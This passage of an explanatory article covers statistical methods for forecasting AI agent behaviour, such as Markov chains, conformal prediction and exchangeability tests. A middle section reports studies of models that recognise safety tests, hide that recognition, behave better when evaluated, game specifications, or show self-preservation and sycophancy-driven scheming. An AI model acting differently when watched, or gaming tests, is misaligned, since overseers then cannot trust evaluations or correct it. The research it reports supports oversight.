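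Their full results point the other way. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. Four is also too small a factor if length means human time, because short tasks take a person at most 5 minutes and long ones at least 30. With a factor of six, all ten models did better than the constant rate implies. Five of them show the range:

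| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, constant rate × 4 | Long tasks, constant rate × 6 | Long tasks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 17.4% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 16.0% | 62.6% |

This doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as an episode goes on. The long tasks were different from the short ones, and the time a person needs for a task is a poor predictor of how many steps an agent takes. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes average success fall more slowly than it would at any single failure rate.

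The researchers attribute the supposed acceleration to correlated errors, since an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. If a single error ruins the task, though, correlation has the opposite effect. With an average error risk of 2% per step, independent errors leave 60% of 25-step episodes error-free. If half of the episodes instead have no risk and the other half have a 4% risk per step, 68% are error-free, because the errors are concentrated in fewer episodes. Correlation does harm when the agent could otherwise have noticed and repaired its mistakes. Determining which case applies requires data on individual steps.

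Khanal and colleagues examine individual steps to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent. They look for high entropy in the tools used over a window of five calls, and a window meets their threshold only if it includes at least four different tools. The measure would therefore miss an agent that repeats one call forever, and it could flag a capable agent that is using a sensible variety of tools. DeepSeek V3 triggered it in 19% of very long episodes, although it was among the most successful models. A Markov chain can also produce such windows by chance, and is more likely to do so in longer episodes. Comparing the real records with reorderings that have the same transition counts would show whether the windows are more common than expected by chance.

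The clearest evidence that errors lead to more errors comes from an experiment that changed the models' earlier answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy at each step fell as the episode continued. They then replaced the earlier answers in the model's context with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the context contained, the more often the model made a new one at the same point in the task. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reasoned before answering did not. For a model with this weakness, "working" is too coarse a label, and an observer should at least separate work with no visible mistakes from work that follows one.

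## When future episodes differ from past ones

A Markov chain can closely fit a thousand past episodes and still predict future ones badly if they involve a new model, a new payment provider or different customers. Correcting the forecast requires knowing whether the agent or its environment has changed, because every transition probability depends on both.

### Separating the policy from the environment

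The chance of moving from state i to state j is

$$P(j\mid i)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid i)\,E(j\mid i,a)$$

where π(a | i) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state i, and E(j | i, a) is the probability that the environment responds with j. An observer who counts only moves between states estimates the left side. One who also records actions and results can estimate both factors on the right, and replace either when it changes.

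Suppose the refund agent retries after 80% of errors, and the payment tool fails on 10% of calls. The chance that a call fails and the agent retries is 10% × 80% = 8%. If the tool's error rate rises to 40%, that chance rises to 32%, provided the agent still retries after 80% of errors.

The forecast for the whole episode changes too. Suppose retries fail as often as first calls, and an error without a retry ends the episode. With an error rate of e, the agent eventually completes a call with probability (1 − e)/(1 − 0.8e). This probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88, so an episode that needs five such calls succeeds with probability 0.53 instead of 0.90, although the agent has not changed.

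But the retry rate may not stay at 80%. When errors are common, an episode is more likely to contain several, and the agent may give up after the second or third. The harness may cut off repeated calls, or the operator may notice the errors and rewrite the agent's instructions.

An agent's retry rate can change even if its policy does not. Suppose 80% of the old errors were time-outs, which the agent retries 95% of the time, and the rest were permission errors, which it retries 20% of the time, giving an overall retry rate of 80%. If the chance of an error rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and all the additional errors are permission errors, the chance of an error followed by a retry is 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.14, less than half of the 0.32 forecast from the old retry rate. The overall rate depends on the mix of errors, which comes from the environment, so an observer applying a policy to new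 conditions needs separate labels for situations that the agent treats differently.

### Changed models and harnesses

Replacing an agent's model changes its policy, and some behaviours may improve while others get worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5, but less than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. A shop that switched from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 might therefore see more refunds to impostors but fewer refunds above its set limit.

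A model's behaviour can also change while its overall score stays similar. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, but its net accuracy score was about the same.

A different harness can change behaviour even if the model stays the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Settings also matter. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, but the size of this effect differed substantially between models. An observer therefore can't safely use the effect measured on one model to adjust a forecast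 for another.

Records from before an agent was updated are still somewhat useful for predicting the new version, because the observer can link the two versions with a joint prior, as they can link different kinds of task.

### Memory carried between episodes

If an agent keeps notes, one episode can change the next. Suppose the refund agent succeeds with probability 0.9, but after a failure it saves a note that the payment system is unreliable, which lowers its chance of success in the next episode to 0.6. A success followed by a failure then has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a failure followed by a success has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the episodes aren't exchangeable.

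Episodes can influence each other and still be exchangeable. Suppose an agent's actual chance of success started at 1/2, rose to 2/3 after a success and fell to 1/3 after a failure. A success followed by a failure would then have probability 1/6, as would a failure followed by a success. But there is no reason to expect the effects of an agent's notes to balance in this way, and those effects can be large, as Alisch and colleagues found when they swapped agents' histories.

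### Different tasks and adapting users

An agent that retried in 4 of 60 routine refunds and 36 of 40 disputes has an overall retry rate of 0.40. If 70% of next month's episodes are disputes, the expected rate is 0.3 × 4/60 + 0.7 × 36/40 = 0.65. This correction works if the observer knows the new mix and the agent behaves as before within each kind of task.

Safety tests often contain very different tasks from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured how often GPT-5.2 engaged in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how a test works or how its answers will be graded. The rate was 0.12% in real traffic, but between 0.84% and 76.0% in different groups of traditional tests. A forecast based on those tests would have been too high by a factor of 7 to 630. The tests differed from real traffic both in their tasks and in how much they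 looked like tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. (Simulated deployments came much closer to the real rate.)

Users can also adapt to the agent. Suppose some customers discover that it refunds any parcel reported as "arrived empty" without asking for a photograph, and they post this online. Such reports will become more common, and a smaller share of them will be true. Other companies' shopping agents could also learn to make false reports. Reweighting the old episodes can't fully correct for this change, because a false report may look exactly like a true one. A random audit of last month's episodes would be accurate for that month but would miss the change.

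### How well models recognise tests

A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them is a case of "clean until C", where C is that the episode is real. Test episodes are then a misleading guide to real ones, however many the observer has. This happens only if the model can tell the two apart and acts on the difference.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the first of these abilities. It has 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, which 12 models classified by answering up to five questions about each record. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real episode, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between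 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors.

Close rankings are unreliable because the scores also depend on which model produced the real-use records. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every model that judged the records rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

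Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from noticing one during a task. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified tests when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

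The newer model was much better at identifying tests but mentioned them less. This weakens a common check, in which a developer compares how often a model says it is being tested during safety tests and during live traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates in both for Beam, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The similar rates are some evidence that the other tests are realistic, but the check would miss a model that recognises tests without mentioning them.

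Reading the model's internal activity might solve this problem. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, used simple classifiers to detect test recognition in the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But a prompt can come from a test without the model recognising it as one. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. With no special instructions, the sign appeared in 90.8% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam and in 7.7% of answers to real users' messages.

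They tried to predict the section sign from the model's internal activity with three families of methods, and none worked reliably. An observer therefore can't yet sort episodes by whether the model took them for tests. The sign also appeared in at most 6.3% of answers in two sets of agent tasks, even when the instructions stated that the interaction was an evaluation, so it may not be a useful label for multi-step episodes.

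### Whether models act differently in tests

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, in English and five Indian languages. They paired each request with each of five introductions, which produced 47,880 answers. An introduction that announced a scored safety test raised the refusal rate by 13.8 percentage points for harmful requests and 3.9 points for harmless ones, compared with a plain introduction.

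Models might react to being watched rather than to being tested. To separate the two, Garg and colleagues compared two introductions that both told the model its answers would be logged. Refusals of harmful requests were 4.6 points higher when the introduction added that an AI safety team would review the answers. The experiment shows that these models respond to information about tests, but it did not measure how often they would recognise a test without being told. It used single answers from models with their reasoning mode off, so the effect on agents could be larger or smaller.

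Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and little effect elsewhere. Ordinary tests may therefore underestimate how often the model would help with misuse in deployment. But Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also suspect a test when it encountered real misuse, and would behave more as it did in the ordinary tests.

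*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no sign that recognising tests was hiding bad behaviour. Suppressing test recognition did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models tested. However, Qwen3-30B-Thinking's self-preservation score fell from 33.2% to between 22% and 27% both when the researchers suppressed test recognition and when they tried to strengthen it. The result is hard to interpret because altering the model's internal activity may have disrupted its behaviour in other ways.

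These studies show that recognising tests sometimes changes an agent's behaviour, but the size of the change varies, so an observer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Even a small change can matter a great deal for rare acts. Suppose an agent commits a harmful act in 2% of the episodes it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real episodes for tests, the act occurs in 0.2% of tests and 1.8% of real episodes. Running more tests would estimate the 0.2% more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 1.8%.

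Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't remove its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were in a test at 15% to 55%. A more realistic test environment may not remove all suspicion either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. It notes that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use.

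### What past decisions can rule out

Sometimes the observer knows how the environment will change but has records only from before the change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove what the observer can infer from such records about an agent that pursues a known goal and accurately understood its old environment.

They suppose that the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of other variables and hidden factors. Such a model also predicts what would happen if someone forced a variable to a certain value. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its model, where utility Y lies between 0 and 1. They call the agent "grounded" if its model gives the correct probability of every result of every decision in the training environment. The observer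 also knows these probabilities but can't see the agent's model.

Now someone fixes a variable Z at the value z. For example, the shop might start using one payment provider for every refund. Many internal models fit the old records equally well but make different predictions for the new setting. The agent is weakly predictable if at least one decision is suboptimal under all of these models, because the observer can then rule that decision out. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

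The condition in Theorem 1 uses three numbers for each decision, all from the training environment. Let p be the probability that Z has the value z, let q be the probability that Z has this value and the situation is c, and let u be the average utility when both are true. The observer can rule out decision d* in situation c if and only if some other decision d satisfies

$$\frac{q_d\,u_d}{1-p_d+q_d}-\frac{1-p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}u_{d^*}}{1-p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}>0$$

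The subscripts show which decision the agent took. If the agent has no information about the situation before it decides, q equals p, both denominators equal 1, and the condition becomes

$$p_d\,u_d\ >\ p_{d^*}u_{d^*}+1-p_{d^*}$$

The left side is the worst case for d. The observer knows how well d worked where Z already had the value z in training, but where Z had another value, forcing it to z might have reduced the utility to 0. The right side is the best case for d*, in which forcing Z to z would have raised the utility to 1 wherever Z had another value. If the worst case for d is better than the best case for d*, a grounded agent that maximises utility won't choose d*.

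This condition is hard to meet. If the decision doesn't affect Z, p is the same for both decisions, so the left side is at most p and the right side is at least 1 − p. The observer can therefore rule something out only if z held in more than half of the training cases.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and Z stands for blood pressure:

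| Type | Z | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

The observer sees only how often each treatment works at each blood pressure, not the patients' types. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Only types 1 and 4, or 40% of patients, had that value in training. Treatment 1 worked for both types and treatment 0 for one of them. For the other 60% of patients, nobody knows how either treatment would work once Z is 1.

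In the worst case for treatment 1, it works for none of that 60% and treatment 0 works for all of them, so treatment 1's advantage is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't tell which treatment is better.

The paper gives two internal models that agree on everything in the training data but lead to opposite choices. Under one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. More patients from the old environment wouldn't help the observer tell which model the system uses.

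### Unknown changes and several environments

The observer can conclude even less if the agent learns that something has changed but not how. Suppose the medical system knows only that patients' blood pressure now has different causes. Every patient's value may have switched, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Nobody would have seen any patient treated in their new condition, so either treatment might now always work or never work. Bellot and colleagues prove that when the kind of change is completely unknown, the lower bound is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the records contain, so the observer can't rule out any decision.

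Partial information about the change helps somewhat. If the observer and the system both know that Z is 1 for 90% of the new patients, compared with 40% in training, the lower bound for treatment 1's advantage rises from −1 to −0.55, while the lower bound for treatment 0's advantage stays at −1.

Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range. Suppose the shop will soon use only payment provider B and serve only foreign customers, and the refund agent has to choose between retrying a failed payment and handing the case to a human. In the ordinary records, 20% of episodes had both provider B and a foreign customer, and in those, retrying had an average utility of 0.9 and handing over had 0.1. Under the new conditions, utility in the other 80% could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the overall average could be as low as 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for retrying and as high as 0.2 × 0.1 +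 0.8 = 0.82 for handing over. The observer therefore can't rule out that the agent will hand the case over.

The shop has also run a trial with provider B alone, in which 60% of customers were foreign and the average utilities for them were the same. The worst case for retrying is now 0.54 and the best case for handing over is 0.46, so the observer can rule out handing over, provided the agent's internal model is accurate for both the trial and ordinary work. The theorem for several environments uses the best bound for each decision, so adding an environment can narrow the range but never widen it.

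### How this differs from exchangeability

Exchangeability gives probabilities for future episodes only if they are symmetric with the past ones, but it doesn't require the agent to have a goal or understand anything. The approach of Bellot and colleagues allows the environment to change, but it requires the observer to know the agent's goal and assume that the agent pursues it competently. It identifies decisions that the agent won't make, but gives no probabilities for the rest.

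The two approaches are complementary, because the theorem takes the probabilities in the old environment as known, and an observer who estimates them from a finite record has to assume something like exchangeability for the old episodes. The observer must also have seen the results of every decision, including those the agent considers worse, so the agent must have explored. The theorem also assumes that the agent's internal model has not changed in other ways, so an update to the AI model could invalidate the conclusion.

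### Objections to treating agents as maximisers

Current agents don't behave like consistent maximisers. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same task soon diverge, whereas an exact maximiser would vary its choices only between equally good options. Sinha and colleagues showed that earlier mistakes in a model's context can cause new ones, which is hard to explain as the pursuit of a goal. Longer reasoning also changes how often models exploit flaws, which is hard to reconcile with the theory because the environment and the intended goal are the same however long the model reasons.

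Bellot and colleagues deal with some of these problems by weakening their assumptions. An agent might notice a difference between two decisions only if their expected utilities differ by more than some amount λ, and the difference in Theorem 1 must then exceed λ instead of 0. Other relaxations widen the bounds in the medical example:

| What the observer assumes | Lower bound on treatment 1's advantage | Lower bound on treatment 0's advantage |
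|---|---|---|
| Exact internal model, known goal | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Internal probabilities within 0.1 of the truth | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A different goal, met in at least 90% of the cases where treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| A goal with no known link to whether treatment works | −1 | −1 |

The last row describes the most serious difficulty for real agents, because developers know what they rewarded in training but not what goal, if any, the model acquired. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* links some apparent scheming by models to a tendency to please the researchers testing them. Such a model might seem to have one goal with researchers and another with customers. An observer could describe both as a single goal of pleasing whoever is present, but would then need to know what each person seems to want.

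The objections weaken the theorem's positive results much more than its negative ones. If an agent isn't a maximiser, it may make a decision that the theorem rules out. But when the records can't determine what even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal would do, dropping the assumptions of rationality and a known goal only adds to the agents that could fit the same records. To narrow the range, the observer would need either records from conditions closer to the new ones or a different assumption about the agent.

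## Prediction sets and tests based on reordering episodes

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal and doesn't want to choose a prior can still make forecasts if the episodes are exchangeable. Conformal prediction does this by ranking. The observer gives each episode a score for how unusual it is, then finds where the new episode's score falls among the past ones. With past scores s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub> and a new score s<sub>n+1</sub>, the conformal p-value is

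$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n:\ s_i\ge s_{n+1}\}}{n+1}$$

where # means "the number of".

Suppose the score is the number of steps, and three of 99 past refund episodes took at least as many steps as the new one. The p-value is then 4/100, or 0.04. If all 100 episodes are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever the agent's policy.

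A small p-value for a finished episode is evidence against exchangeability. Before an episode starts, the observer can collect every outcome that would have a p-value above 0.05. This collection is a prediction set, and it contains the actual outcome with probability at least 95%.

Conformal prediction never uses the stronger i.i.d. assumption, but Vovk explains that any prediction method valid for i.i.d. data has a conformal counterpart that is nearly as precise.

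### A limit on the number of steps

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule. For a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − α, the observer multiplies 1 − α by n + 1, where n is the number of past episodes, rounds up to a whole number k, and takes the k-th smallest past score. With 99 past episodes, the limit is the 95th smallest step count for a target of 95% and the largest for a target of 99%. Above 99% no finite limit is possible, because the new episode has a 1% chance of being the longest of the 100, and the past episodes don't show how long it could then be.

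The same reasoning applies to several future episodes. If there are no ties, the longest of n past and m future episodes is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that none of the next m is longer than the longest past one is therefore n/(n + m). With 99 past episodes, this chance is 0.99 for the next episode, 0.90 for the next 11 and 0.50 for the next 99.

These figures are close to the rule of succession's for clean records, but they have a different meaning. The rule of succession gives a probability for the future given the record the observer has seen, while the conformal figure is an average over all the records the observer might have seen. Suppose an agent commits a harmful act in 1% of episodes, independently. After 100 clean episodes, the next 100 are all clean with probability 0.37, which is less than 100/200. The guarantee still holds because it limits only the chance of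 seeing 100 clean episodes and then at least one harmful act in the next 100. That chance is 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23, below the permitted 0.50.

If a shop sets one limit and keeps using it, the true share of future episodes within that limit depends on the record of past episodes used to set it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a formula for how this share varies. With 99 independent past episodes, a 95% limit and no ties, the share follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. It averages 95%, but for one record in ten it is below about 92%. With 999 past episodes, the 92% figure becomes about 94%.

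### Scoring the whole trajectory

Suppose the observer makes a separate 95% prediction set for each of ten steps. At least one step will fall outside its set in 5% of episodes if the misses always happen together, in 40% if they are independent, and in 50% if they never overlap. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, states more generally that if each of K steps has an error rate of at most α, the error rate for the whole trajectory can be as high as Kα.

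The usual Bonferroni correction limits each step's error rate to α/K. For ten steps and a total error rate of 5%, each step's set can have an error rate of at most 0.5%. The observer then needs at least 199 past episodes before these sets can rule anything out, compared with 19 for a single 95% set.

A single score for the whole trajectory avoids the problem. In *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, Pang and Margellos (2025) subtract an allowance from the prediction error at each step, because some steps are harder to predict than others, and use the largest result as the score. They choose the allowances from one half of the record and rank scores from the other half, so that the choice doesn't disturb exchangeability. The episodes must be exchangeable, but the steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way. On three simulated data sets and one real one,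 all numerical, the prediction regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those from the best earlier method.

For labelled steps, an observer could take the score from a Markov chain fitted to a separate part of the record. The guarantee holds even if the chain is wrong. For the earlier agent that always calls a tool exactly twice and then submits, the fitted chain gives each call an even chance of leading to another call. If the score is the improbability of the whole trajectory, every past episode has a probability of 1/4, and the prediction set contains episodes with one or two calls. If the score is the improbability of the least likely step, the set contains episodes with any number of calls, because the least likely step in each has a probability of 1/2. Both sets contain what the agent will do, but the second is useless for forecasting the number of calls.

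### Coverage for different kinds of task

The 95% is an average over episodes. Suppose 60% of episodes are routine refunds, which always stay within the step limit, and 40% are disputes, which stay within it 87.5% of the time. The average is 95%, but each dispute has a one in eight chance of exceeding the limit.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that exact coverage for each individual prompt is impossible with finite data without strong assumptions. Coverage for each kind of task is easier, because the observer can rank a new dispute among past disputes alone. This requires only partial exchangeability, meaning that episodes are exchangeable with others of the same kind. With 40 past disputes, the 95% upper limit on the new dispute's step count is the 39th smallest past count, and no finite limit is possible for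 coverage above about 97.6%.

### Results for language-model systems

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) forecast how many tokens an agent will use, which largely determines its cost. They recorded 11,712 episodes in which six models attempted 240 tasks. Their program predicts a 90% range, then widens it by an amount based on its errors on separate calibration tasks. The ranges it predicted before an episode began contained the actual usage 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for ranges the agent estimated after inspecting the task.

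This is a large improvement, but coverage is still below 90%. Ouyang and colleagues measured coverage on the 48 tasks they had repeated many times. This is a small sample, so chance may explain part of the shortfall. These tasks may also have differed from the calibration tasks.

The program compared better with other methods when it forecast during an episode than when it forecast beforehand. Before the start, its average error across all models and sets of tasks was 2.2% larger than the best competing method's. Once it could update after each call to the model, its error was 27.8% smaller. The steps an agent has already taken help predict the rest of the episode.

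Li tested the Bonferroni correction on a two-step security agent that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, both prediction sets contained the correct label 92.7% of the time on average, against a target of 90%. When Li calibrated the first step on one data set and used it on another, the prediction sets never contained the correct label, even where the model's top choice was right 78% of the time. Nearly all of these sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the failure without knowing the correct labels.

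Exchangeability can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), language models answered questions after seeing other agents' answers. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. For questions on which the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while the average coverage that an operator would monitor was still 76%.

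In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks a model the same question several times and ranks its answers by how often they occur. The score is the rank of the highest-ranked acceptable answer. Mouzouni uses these scores to estimate how often the most common answer is acceptable. The estimates ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on a general knowledge exam to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on questions that test for common misconceptions. The experiments used single answers, so they don't show how well the method works for multi-step episodes. Mouzouni also found that a language model used as a judge approved between 38% and 94% of incorrect answers. An observer who uses such a judge to score episodes may therefore get valid forecasts of the judge's verdicts but poor forecasts of actual success.

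*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of uncertainty in agents. It reviews 120 papers and tests four models in episodes of up to 50 steps. Its first conclusion is that an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated for the whole episode. An agent is calibrated if, for example, the statements it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If it is 90% confident at each of two steps and right 90% of the time at each, both steps are right in between 80% and 90% of episodes, depending on how the errors overlap.

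In these experiments, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the episodes. An observer should therefore separately check forecasts made at different points in an episode.

### Coverage when episodes are not exchangeable

Barber and colleagues calculate how much coverage an observer can lose when exchangeability fails. The observer gives each past episode i a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data. Let d<sub>i</sub> be the largest change in the probability of any event when episode i and the new episode trade places. Then

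$$\text{lost coverage}\ \le\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

If the episodes are exchangeable, every d<sub>i</sub> is zero and no coverage is lost. If they are independent and no event's probability differs by more than δ<sub>i</sub> between episode i and the new one, then d<sub>i</sub> is at most 2δ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub>².

Suppose the shop changed its payment provider after the 50th of 99 episodes, and the change altered the probability of any event by at most 0.2. For the first 50 episodes d<sub>i</sub> is at most 0.36, and for the rest it is zero. The bound then depends on the weights:

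| Weights | Most coverage lost | Highest target with a finite limit |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 18 points | 99% |
| Shrinking by 3% per episode into the past | 6 points | 97% |
| Shrinking by 5% per episode into the past | 3 points | just under 95% |
| 0 for the first 50, 1 for the rest | none | 98% |

Dropping the old episodes is best if the observer knows when the change happened. If the date is unknown, giving older episodes smaller weights offers some protection but reduces the amount of usable data. With the 5% rate, a 95% target no longer has a finite limit.

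Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version of the bound that depends only on changes in the scores. If the new provider sends differently worded messages but the agent takes the same number of steps, a limit on steps loses no coverage. Neither version gives the size of d<sub>i</sub>, so the observer would need other evidence for the 0.2 assumed in the example.

Predictions can change the behaviour they predict. Binny and Dixit study moving agents, such as self-driving cars, that predict each other's paths. If one car leaves more room because its predictions are uncertain, the others react, and the prediction errors measured earlier may no longer apply. Their method collects new data after each adjustment and recalculates the safety distance. They prove that this process settles if each change in behaviour leads to a smaller change in the next round. For example, the safety distance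 might go from 20 to 24, then 26, then 27, and approach 28. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

A shop's customers might react similarly to a published refund limit. The shop would then need a new set of episodes after each change to the limit, and the limit might not settle if customers reacted strongly.

### Betting against exchangeability

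Repeating an ordinary test for change after every new episode would eventually produce a false alarm. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews a method based on betting that avoids this.

After each episode, the observer calculates its conformal p-value among all episodes so far, breaking ties at random. If the episodes are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor starts with $1 and, before each p-value, chooses a function f whose average between 0 and 1 is 1. When the p-value p arrives, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by f(p). These bets are fair under exchangeability, and the wealth is called a test martingale. Ville's inequality (1939) then gives a chance of at most 1/C that the wealth ever reaches C times the stake. The observer can therefore reject exchangeability at the 5% level when the wealth reaches $20, however often they check.

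Suppose the bettor multiplies the wealth by 1.6 when the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.4 otherwise. Suppose also that the payment system then slows down, and 80% of new episodes have p-values below 0.5. The logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19 per episode, so $1 becomes $20 after about 16 episodes.

The bettor would do much worse if 100 ordinary episodes came before the slowdown, because the same bets would typically have reduced the $1 to less than a billionth of a dollar by then. Vovk describes one solution, the CUSUM procedure, which measures how much the wealth has grown since its lowest point. Its guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually happen, though the observer can control how often. Slow detection is also a risk because new episodes join the record that later ones are compared with, so the p-values gradually start to look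 ordinary again.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring deployed systems as the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) adapts the tests to free text by relaxing the requirement that bets be fair. When a language model grades the episodes, a fall in grades may mean that the agent has got worse or that the grader has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates these explanations with a second bet, on how the grader scores a set of reference items. A change in the agent doesn't affect those scores, so the observer rarely mistakes it for a change in the grader. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that scores can also cause problems when a learning system produces the scores used to monitor it.

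### Tests for memory between episodes

For a record that is already complete, the observer can calculate an e-value, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A value of 20 or more rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (Koning, 2023) shows how to make an e-value from any non-negative measure of a pattern, by dividing the measure's value for the actual record by its average over all reorderings. E-values from independent records can be multiplied. If three shops each get an e-value of 3 for the same agent, the combined value is 27, which is enough to reject the hypothesis even though no shop could reject it alone. Koning multiplies e-values across basketball players to test whether a successful shot makes the next one more likely to succeed.

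An agent that keeps notes may have a similar dependence between episodes. Vovk (2023), in *Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives*, tests for it by comparing exchangeability with a mixture of Markov chains that has uniform priors on the transition probabilities. Suppose an agent succeeds ten times and then fails ten times:

1. The mixture gives this sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/110 × 1/10 = 1/2200. The factors are for the first result, the moves after a success and the moves after a failure.
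2. It gives all sequences with ten successes and ten failures a total probability of 1/11.
3. Given the number of successes, the mixture therefore gives this order a probability of 1/200.
4. Under exchangeability, each of the 184,756 possible orders is equally likely. The e-value is 184,756/200, or about 924.

This is strong evidence against exchangeability. If the same 20 results came in an order where a result matched the one before it about half the time, the e-value would be about 0.3.

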